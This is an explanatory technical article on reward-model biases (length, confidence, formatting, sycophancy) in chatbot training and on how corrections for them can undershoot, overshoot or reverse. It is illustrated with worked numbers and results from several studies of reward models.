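# When corrections for reward-model bias go too far: terse, hedging and contrarian preferences

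## What is a reward-model bias, and when has a correction gone too far?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as explaining a tax rule or drafting a letter of complaint. A reward model is biased when its score depends on some surface property of the response, such as length, more than that property is worth to the reader. Researchers have worked on corrections since at least 2023, but a correction that is too strong leaves a reward model that gives answers lower scores for being long or confident. To judge whether a correction has gone too far, one has to know how the scores arise and how much the property was worth to the reader.

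### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. People supply many of the labels, but not all. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets with different sources of labels. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, which draws on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, the answer with more upvotes is labeled better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and the one labeled worse came from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful output.

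The standard bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that response A beats response B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the dataset. Only the gap between two responses to the same prompt enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The formula also has no place for the reason an answer won. If longer answers win more often than shorter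 ones, a score that rises with length fits the labels better, whatever the annotators had in mind.

Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. Longer answers do, on average, contain somewhat more of what the reader needs, but suppose this justifies a rise of only 0.2. If two answers differ in length by 200 tokens and otherwise score alike, the longer one leads by 1.0, so the reward model predicts that it will be preferred 73% of the time. With a rise of 0.2 per 100 tokens, it would lead by 0.4 and be preferred 60% of the time.

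### From scores to a trained language model

The language model that developers train on the scores is the policy. It starts as a copy of a reference policy, normally a model that has already learned from good sample answers. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge the policy for straying from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

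maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

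Small slopes matter because of the exponential. β is often well below one; Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs. With β at 0.1, the longer answer's lead of 1.0 multiplies its odds against the shorter answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, whereas the justified lead of 0.4 would multiply them by about 55. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution but move toward it. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a slope of "0.5 per 100 tokens" means little without knowing β and how much scores differ for other reasons.

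A reward model can steer output even if the developer doesn't train the policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the length slope is 0.5 per 100 tokens, 200 extra tokens add 1.0 to a response's reward, so it can beat a response that scores up to 1.0 higher on everything else. With a slope of 0.2, the same extra tokens offset a deficit of only 0.4.

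Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, and developers can minimise it directly on the preference pairs. The quantity β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] is the policy's implicit reward, and it can have a length slope like any other reward. In the example, a slope of 0.5 per 100 tokens at β = 0.1 means that the log ratio rises by 5 with every 100 tokens.

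### Four biases and where they come from

Length is the best-documented bias. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These preferences are mild, but the reward models trained on them relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a plot of 4,000 outputs. They treat length as a confounder that correlates with quality and also sways annotators who tend to prefer longer text.

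A second tendency is to reward answers that sound confident. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted features from seven preference datasets and estimated how much each feature changes the win rate, controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, responses that express uncertainty or deflect win 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers win 8 points more often. In PRISM, however, where people discussed values and controversial topics, responses that assert definitive opinions win 8 points less often. The study left out questions with objectively correct answers, so its figures cannot show whether people reward confidence in a wrong answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached a stated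 confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response had lost its original comparison.

Formatting bias is a preference for headings, bullet points and bold type where prose would serve as well. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, Markdown-style formatting raises the win rate by 19 points, with length accounted for. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the training data of the Skywork reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list or similar structure, that response won 65.5% of the time.

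Sycophancy is a bias towards agreeing with whatever view the prompt contains. For example, one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' test prompts asks whether modern art isn't "just lazy compared to classical techniques". The suspected source is annotators who like to hear that they are right. But there is only weak evidence that dedicated reward models exaggerate this preference. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic version of an answer about as often as people did. General-purpose language models used as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

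### What the reward ought to depend on

A feature that reward models favour is not necessarily a bias. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. One of their baselines gives a rough idea of how much the benefit of length varies across datasets. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest, which is best-of-8 with length as the only reward. The longest answers beat the same model's ordinary answers in 57% of simulated comparisons on Stack, 52% on RLCD and 48% on WebGPT. The simulated judges may also be biased towards length, so even the Stack figure may be too high.

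The target is how much the reward should depend on a feature. Zero is the obvious candidate, and one popular evaluation uses something close to it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a win rate, which is how often an automatic judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers, then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves open whether a reward should give a longer answer any credit.

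Other researchers have chosen targets that differ from zero, or that are zero only under a condition:

- Bharadwaj and colleagues take the human rate. They rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while trying to leave the rest alone, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. A reward model should pick the rewritten answer about as often as the human majority does.
- Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, reject global length neutrality as a goal. They ask only that length make no difference once correctness is fixed, so that a wordy correct answer and a concise one beat a wrong answer equally often.
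- Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the target vary with the prompt. By their account, someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer.
- *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) starts from the objection that the expected length is ill-defined for many queries. Its remedy is to have the user state a length, which then serves as the target.

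A single slope is not enough to judge how a reward treats confidence. Fein and colleagues want a direct correct answer to score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. A reward with that ordering favors confidence in correct answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, so its average slope on confidence could be near zero, as could that of a reward that ignores confidence completely.

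More preference data of the same kind will not settle which target is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same labels equally well. A spurious feature can also look just like a useful one. Somebody has to decide what the feature is worth, or measure it separately.

### Too little, too much, and the wrong sign

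An undercorrection leaves the reward more dependent on the feature than the target allows. An overcorrection moves the dependence past the target. A reversal is an overcorrection that flips the sign of the dependence, so that the reward penalises what it used to favour. The table applies these terms to the running example, with a starting slope of 0.5 per 100 tokens and a target of 0.2. The last column gives the longer answer's predicted win rate in the pair whose lengths differ by 200 tokens.

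| Subtracted per 100 tokens | Slope left | Outcome | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no correction | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | undercorrection | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | target reached | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | overcorrection | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | overcorrection with reversal | 40% |

In the row where the slope reaches zero, the developer measures a length effect of 0.5 and removes all of it. The word "debiasing" seems to call for this, but it overshoots the target of 0.2 by 0.2. If the target were zero, removing the full 0.5 would be exactly right, and removing only 0.3 would be an undercorrection. Correction strength is the share of the measured effect that the developer removes. In this example, 60% reaches the target, 100% overcorrects, and 140% reverses the effect. Nobody sets out to remove 140% of an effect, but it can happen when the slope is estimated on the wrong set of responses.

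Training amplifies the damage. With β again at 0.1, the target slope multiplies the longer answer's odds by 55, while the reversed slope divides them by 55. A slope of zero leaves the odds the same as under the reference policy, so training doesn't encourage detail even where detail would help.

Lamparth and colleagues use "bias substitution" for a different failure, in which a correction to one feature makes the trained policy exploit another. Measuring the length slope will not reveal it. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.3 and hits the target exactly. Extra words now raise the score less than before, but confident phrasing still raises it, so training may produce a policy that drops its caveats. Substitution can happen with or without an overcorrection, which concerns only the reward's dependence on the feature the developer set out to correct.

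Authors define overcorrection differently. Fein and colleagues use the word when a reward model's preference changes sign, so that it now penalises verbosity. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply it to any preference for a feature that falls below the human rate. Bu and colleagues use it when the reward model suppresses the effect of length so much that it picks the wrong response on prompts where length matters. Lamparth and colleagues use it only when the true quality of the trained policy's answers falls and no other spurious feature has shifted, whether the correction was too large or removed something useful.

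These usages differ when the slope is exactly zero. Fein and colleagues would not call this an overcorrection, because the sign has not flipped. Bharadwaj and colleagues would, if the human rate corresponds to a slope of 0.2. Under the other two usages, the slope alone is not enough to tell, and one would have to check how the reward model scores answers to prompts that call for detail, or check the answers of a policy trained on it. A paper can therefore truthfully report that its method produced no reversal even if the method made the answers worse.

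## Why do corrections overshoot?

A correction can overshoot because the feature was useful to readers, because the developer subtracted too much, because the estimate came from the wrong comparison, or because the corrective examples nearly all favoured one side. These causes can occur together, but they need different fixes.

### The feature carries information

Length can correlate with quality in two ways. A writer who knows tax law well may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. Her knowledge is a confounder, a common cause that makes both rise together. Cutting her filler would not make her less accurate, and a model that pads its answers doesn't gain her knowledge, so a reward can stop crediting length here without making answers worse for the reader. Length can also be a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to an effect. If a reader needs the exceptions to a tax rule,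 the decision to cover them leads to a longer answer, and the added sentences leave the reader better informed. A penalty on length then discourages the model from covering the exceptions.

Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, but Lamparth and colleagues describe it as a mediator for several mechanisms, including informativeness, sycophancy and the model's uncertainty. If they are right, a single length slope combines effects a developer wants to keep with effects they want to remove.

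In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the response contains that the prompt does not already determine. Their central assumption is that quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

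In the experiments, GPT-4 answered the same questions under different instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with its ordinary answers. Pasting an answer three times over made it longer without adding information, and the longer version lost more often than it won. Asking for detail raised the win rate from 50% to 65.8%, and asking for concision cut it to 16.0%. Extra length therefore helped when it added information, but repetition hurt. The experiments support the direction of each effect, though not the exact formula. Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness, because answers filled with broad, unrelated detail had about the same information mass as ordinary ones but did much worse.

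Hu and colleagues also had people judge the answers, and their judgments give a rough check on whether length control goes too far. The table compares the human win rates with the length-controlled win rate. The last column comes from a second comparison, in which the reference answer was in the same length range as the answer being tested. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

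| GPT-4's answers | People, standard reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled figures are better compared with the last column than with the first, because they estimate what would happen at equal lengths, whereas the people in the first column saw answers of unequal length. Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that length control disagrees badly with human judgement. Using the last column instead shrinks the error from 24 points to 6 on concise answers and from 17 to 10 on enhanced ones. All three errors are still in the same direction, with concise answers rated too high and longer ones too low.

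The same study scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest scores and the detailed answers the highest. Hu and colleagues interpreted this as length bias. But people ranked the answers in the same order, so some of the difference in scores is probably justified, and a correction that removed all of it would overshoot.

Similar reasoning applies to the other features. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is more likely to be correct than one that doesn't. A confident tone is also appropriate when a model's answer is likely to be correct.

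### The coefficient is too large

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two origins of overcorrection. In scale overshoot, the feature is worthless in itself and the developer has subtracted too much of it, so a smaller coefficient repairs the damage. In target misspecification, the feature is partly informative and the correction has removed the informative part. Rescaling generally cannot bring that back. (A sweep over correction strengths can help to tell them apart.)

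In the running example, which falls somewhere between the two, extra length is worth 0.2 per 100 tokens, and subtracting 0.3 instead of 0.5 corrects the reward. A single number is enough only because extra length is worth the same on every prompt. If 100 extra tokens were instead worth 0.4 on half the prompts and nothing on the other half, the average would still be 0.2, and subtracting 0.3 would still leave a slope of 0.2. That slope would be half the correct value for the first group and too high for the second, and no single coefficient would fit both.

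More data would not necessarily help. Lamparth and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Tsipras and colleagues on image classifiers that must withstand small malicious changes to their input. In a simple statistical model, a classifier that uses only the one robust feature stays below perfect accuracy even with unlimited data, while a classifier that can use every feature comes arbitrarily close to it. The accuracy lost by ignoring a predictive feature is due to the data distribution.

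One source of scale overshoot is a penalty coefficient that nobody fitted to the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used penalty that subtracts a fixed amount for every character of the response, and sets it at 0.001 points per character for every reward model it compares. But reward models score on different scales. On the same GPT-4 answers, the average gap between detailed and concise versions ran from 1.3 points in one of Hu and colleagues' ten reward models to 5.0 in another. If the detailed answers were 1,500 characters longer, the penalty would take 1.5 points off that gap. The first reward model would then score the concise answers higher on average, while the second would keep 70% of its original gap.

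Corrections can also overshoot when two of them remove the same bias. A developer who removes a slope of 0.5 by curating the training data, and then subtracts another 0.5 from the score, ends with −0.5. Measuring the slope again before the second correction prevents this. Huang and colleagues do so in one variant, applying the fixed penalty first and then fitting a calibration to the penalised scores.

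Normalisation can then enlarge whatever error remains. PPO implementations commonly divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. If a correction has halved it, every remaining slope, including any with the wrong sign, becomes twice as steep as it would have been with the original standard deviation.

### The slope comes from the wrong comparison

A correction will overshoot if the measurement overstated the effect, even when the developer removes exactly the intended share. This usually happens when developers measure the effect across prompts but correct it within them. Training and best-of-N sampling depend on how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, but a regression of score on length that pools all prompts also picks up differences between prompts.

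Huang and colleagues' calibration pools a large collection of scored responses, fits a smooth curve of score against length, and subtracts the curve's height at each response's length from that response's score. In their alignment experiments, the collection held about 300,000 responses, five to each of some 60,000 prompts. The method needs no retraining and takes about 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that the true difference in quality between two responses averages zero whatever their lengths, so it sets a target of zero for the remaining relationship between score and length. Pooling the responses adds a separate difficulty.

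Suppose one prompt asks for a simple fact and another asks for an explanation of a tax rule. The answers to the tax prompt are longer and happen to score higher. A straight line fitted to the scores of all four answers rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens, so the developer subtracts 0.5 per 100 tokens from each score.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score before | Subtracted | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
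| Simple fact | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Simple fact | 300 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Tax rule | 300 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Tax rule | 500 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Within each prompt, the longer answer led by only 0.2 over 200 tokens, a slope of 0.1 per 100 tokens. After the subtraction it trails by 0.8, a slope of −0.4, and its predicted win rate has dropped from 55% to 31%. Yet a line through the four corrected scores is flat, so a developer who repeats the original measurement will conclude that the correction worked completely. Reaching a target slope of zero required removing only 0.1, and the running example's target of 0.2 required no reduction at all.

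Adding a constant to every score for one prompt also changes the pooled slope, even though it makes no difference to training. For example, adding 1.8 to both scores for the simple fact lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.05. A developer could therefore arrive at very different corrections for two reward models that would train identical policies. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and lengths before calculating the slope removes this problem.

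How often this happens depends on how strongly prompts affect both length and score. It happened in at least one real case, when Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to best-of-N selection. The pooled correlation fell to nearly zero, while several within-prompt correlations became negative.

A slope can also be accurate for the responses on which the developer measured it but wrong for those the policy later writes. For example, a reward might rise by 0.5 per 100 tokens up to 400 tokens and then stay flat. If the developer measures the slope on short answers and subtracts it at every length, the corrected reward is flat up to 400 tokens but falls by 0.5 per 100 tokens after that. If the policy's answers are mostly 600 tokens long, training then shortens them.

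Lamparth and colleagues built a simulated reward with a similar bend, a squared term in the spurious feature, to test how much the choice of audit set matters. When they lowered the feature's average in the audit set by 1.5 standard deviations, the estimated effect fell from 1.0 to −1.4. A developer who corrected the reward using the second audit set would have increased its dependence on the feature. The simulation shows that this can happen, not that it is common, but real reward models are unlikely to be linear in length.

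### The corrective examples favour one side

Developers can also correct a bias by adding preference pairs in which the favoured feature loses. The amount of added data then sets the strength of the correction, as the coefficient does. In one example, the two answers in each pair differ by 200 tokens in length and in nothing else the reward model can detect. The longer answer wins 73% of the time in the original data, which corresponds to the slope of 0.5, and 5% of the time in the added data. Adding about 24 pairs for every 100 original ones lowers the slope to 0.2, and adding about 51 lowers it to zero. With equal numbers of original and added pairs, the longer answer wins 39% of all pairs and the slope is −0.22.

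So one-sided data can reach a target if the developer gets the proportion right. But the labels don't include the reason the short answers won. If every added pair on sycophancy has a user with a mistaken opinion and a winning response that disagrees, "disagree with the user" fits those labels as well as "be correct" does. Pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins would separate the two rules. A flexible model may also learn different rules for different prompts, so the average slope looks right even though the reward is reversed on prompts that resemble the added ones.

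Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, show how a careful design can become one-sided. They rewrite responses in two ways, changing the length while keeping the content, or degrading the content while keeping the length. They want a reward that ignores length when content is fixed, which in principle avoids penalising useful detail. Starting from 699,000 preference pairs, they kept only those in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. They then rewrote one response in each pair to match the other's length and checked whether a reference reward model's preference flipped. They classed a pair as length-biased if most of the rewrites flipped the preference, which happened in 47% of cases. They added the flipped comparisons to the corrective data, with the originally rejected response labelled as preferred.

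The two responses in a flipped comparison are about the same length, so a reward model does not directly learn from them that shorter is better. But the content that originally came in the longer response now loses. If long responses tend to contain examples and caveats, the model may learn to score those lower. The study includes no matching set drawn from pairs in which the shorter response had won, perhaps through a bias towards brevity. Still, the results show no visible reversal of the bias towards length. On human-judged pairs where the preferred answer was much shorter, one reward model chose it 25% of the time before correction and 49% after.

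Some evidence suggests that data curation has caused reversals elsewhere. Fein and colleagues found recent reward models that penalise length, and Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the developers' efforts to control length in the training data. They inferred this from how the data were made, without a controlled comparison of curated and uncurated versions.

### Precedents in image recognition

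Researchers had the same problem earlier in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Most questions that begin "Is there a…" have the answer "yes", so a model can do well without looking at the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark was meant to expose this by giving the training and test sets different distributions of answers for each type of question. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, noticed that the two distributions were roughly the inverse of each other. Many published methods benefited from this, because a model could score well by giving the answers that had been rare in training.

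They showed this with a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It answered 83% of yes/no questions correctly on the test set, more than any published method in their comparison. On held-out questions from the training distribution it scored 55%, while random guessing in the usual training proportions scored 70%.

They also trained a proper model with an adjustable correction. They gave it extra copies of each question paired with a random picture, and penalised it for favouring the correct answer when the picture gave no grounds for it. The table shows the model's accuracy as the weight on this penalty rises. The hard questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

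| Weight | Test set, all | Test set, hard | Training distribution, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Raising the weight from 5 to 12 improves the headline score but makes the model worse on everything else in the table, so a researcher who tuned the weight on the headline score would overshoot. The usual check of ordinary performance missed most of the damage because researchers first retrained their models on a more balanced dataset. That check showed a loss of under 3 points at a weight of 12, instead of more than 10.

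Tests of reward models can have the same flaw. Kim and colleagues' length test contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would get a perfect score.

A second precedent is more about bias substitution than overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues cite "Whac-A-Mole" (Li and colleagues, 2023) among studies in which suppressing one visual cue made a classifier rely on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports results on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which the background and a nearby object are both clues to the label. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background was misleading and by 10.1 when the object was. A method called Sebra reduced the background drop to 3.8 points but increased the object drop to 14.8. This looks like substitution, although the object drop varied by 8 points across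 three training runs. The best score on this measure is a drop of zero, so it doesn't reward a model for reversing the bias, as the VQA-CP test score does.

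## Do current reward models penalise long answers?

Some current reward models penalise long answers, at least when the extra length is padding. Fein and colleagues found that four openly available reward models from 2025 picked out the correct solution to a maths problem less often after a language model had padded it. But the same models tend to score longer answers higher on a broader set of prompts. The papers describing their training data do not show that a length correction caused the penalty on padded solutions.

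### What padding does to a correct answer

Three of the study's five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI trained the fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, as part of their work on *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark for reward models. The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023 and was trained without length correction, so it serves as a comparison.

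The test uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Maths suits the test because a solution can get longer without its answer becoming more or less correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solutions "in a much more verbose way", making them at least two to three times as long while keeping the same final answer. These padded solutions averaged 477 words.

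The researchers counted how often the correct solution outscored the incorrect one, first with the ordinary version and then with the padded one. Guessing would give 50%. If length did not affect scores when correctness stayed the same, the two percentages would be equal.

| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
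| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa favours long answers. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The newer models all become less accurate when the correct solution is much longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B's error rate, for example, rises from 19% to 44%.

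All four newer models score the padded correct answer above the concise wrong one on most problems. Fein and colleagues describe these models as preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones, but that is true of only 29% to 44% of problems, depending on the model.

The figures do set a minimum for how common the penalty is. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 points, so on at least 25 of every 100 problems, the ordinary solution beat the incorrect one but the padded solution lost to it. On those problems, the padded solution must have scored below the ordinary one. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the minimum is only 7.5 in 100.

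The size of the penalty is harder to infer from the drop in accuracy. Suppose padding the correct solution lowers its score by 0.5 points. If it originally led by 0.3, it now loses, but if it led by 2.0, it still wins. A reward model with many narrow leads will therefore lose more accuracy than one with wide leads, even if both penalise padding equally. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy drops nearly twice as much as Skywork-Qwen-8B's, but its penalty is not necessarily nearly twice as large.

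### Removing verbosity from the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without retraining the models. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a final component, the reward head, turns that list into a score. Their method assumes that making an answer more verbose shifts its activation in roughly the same direction whatever the question. It has four steps:

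1. Run padded and ordinary correct solutions through the reward model, and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Average the activations of the padded solutions, subtract the average for the ordinary ones, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction p, called a linear probe.
3. For any new response with activation h, calculate p · h, which measures how far h extends along that direction.
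4. Subtract that part of the activation and pass the rest to the reward head.

The last step replaces h with

h − α (p · h) p

where α is the correction strength. The length experiments used α = 1, which removes the whole component.

Suppose the reward head is a weighted sum that subtracts 0.5 points for each unit along p. A padded solution that extends 3 units along p loses 1.5 points and an ordinary one that extends 1 unit loses 0.5, so verbosity puts the padded solution 1.0 point behind. The projection removes both penalties. If the head instead added 0.5 points per unit, the same projection would remove a 1.0-point lead. The method therefore works whether the reward model favours or penalises verbosity, and the developer doesn't need to know which in advance. With α at 1, it also can't reverse the effect along p, although it will remove any useful information that p carries.

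| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer wins, after | Padded correct answer wins, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The projection closed about three quarters of the gap in three of the newer models. In Skywork-Llama-8B the improvement was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell to chance, as it should have, because its earlier success came from favouring the longer answer.

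Performance elsewhere fell slightly. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy across the five models dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop among the newer models, from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers considered any loss reliably under 5 points acceptable. This margin is generous because about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

### Is length really what the models penalise?

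The padded solutions differ from the ordinary ones in more than length. A small language model was told to add explanation and context to them, and it may also have added repetition or mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe checking the solutions before the rewrite but mention no check afterwards. Hu and colleagues' experiment with pasted answers showed that repetition can make a response lose a comparison even when the judge prefers detail.

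A reward model isn't necessarily wrong to score the padded solution below the ordinary one, since a reader who wants to know how many apples are left could reasonably prefer 171 words to 477. Scoring the padded solution below an incorrect one is much harder to defend, unless the padding introduced an error.

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that in an uncorrected reward model, the reward stops rising with length after roughly 100 tokens. If extra words eventually stop being informative, that could explain the plateau, but not why padding would lower the reward.

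The projection results give some evidence that these models penalise verbose text separately from errors. Removing the direction p changed accuracy on ordinary solutions by less than one point in the four newer models. If padding had mainly made correct solutions look incorrect, p would contain much of what the reward model uses to tell right from wrong, and removing it should have hurt that accuracy.

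Most of Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty, however, survived the projection in the main experiment. This is puzzling because, in a related check, removing a single direction from the model's activations eliminated most of the easily readable information about verbosity. Before the removal, a simple classifier using those activations rated a padded solution as more likely to be padded than an ordinary one 99.9% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 58.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two procedures choose their directions differently, so the comparison is loose, but the remaining penalty could come from something other than verbosity, such as errors in the rewrites.

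Scoring padded versions of the incorrect solutions would help to separate these explanations. If the reward model penalises length, padding should lower their scores too. If padding merely makes the maths harder for the reward model to judge, it should lower the scores of correct solutions and raise those of incorrect ones. The published comparison includes padded versions of only the correct solutions.

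### Other tests point the other way

On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length is positive for all five models. It is 0.61 for DeBERTa, 0.47 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.30 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the largest penalty on padded maths, yet its correlation here is stronger than that of two other models.

However, these correlations are pooled across prompts, so they may partly reflect differences between the prompts, which range from naming a colour of the rainbow to explaining how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket.

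The projection made AllenAI-Llama-8B fairer to padded maths solutions but raised the pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the correction had made an existing length bias worse.

Within-prompt correlations between length and score are much closer to zero. For the newer models, they range from −0.06 to 0.13 on general instructions and from −0.02 to 0.03 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figures suggest that ordinary variation in length hardly affects these models' scores, even though padding lowers them on the same kind of problem. The penalty may begin only at unusual lengths, or it may apply to the style of the padded text. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the only newer model with a negative correlation on general instructions, so it is the most likely to have a penalty that extends beyond padded maths answers.

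RM-Bench, an older benchmark that varies the style and length of right and wrong answers, gives a third view. Its easy pairs give the correct answer the more elaborate style, and its hard pairs give that style to the wrong answer. A reward model that penalised elaborate answers should do better on the hard pairs. Liu and colleagues report the opposite for their models:

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
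|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (previous generation) | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The gap has shrunk from 47 points in the previous generation to between 11 and 36, but its sign has not changed. The elaborate answers have more formatting as well as more words, so a preference for formatting could be hiding a mild penalty on length.

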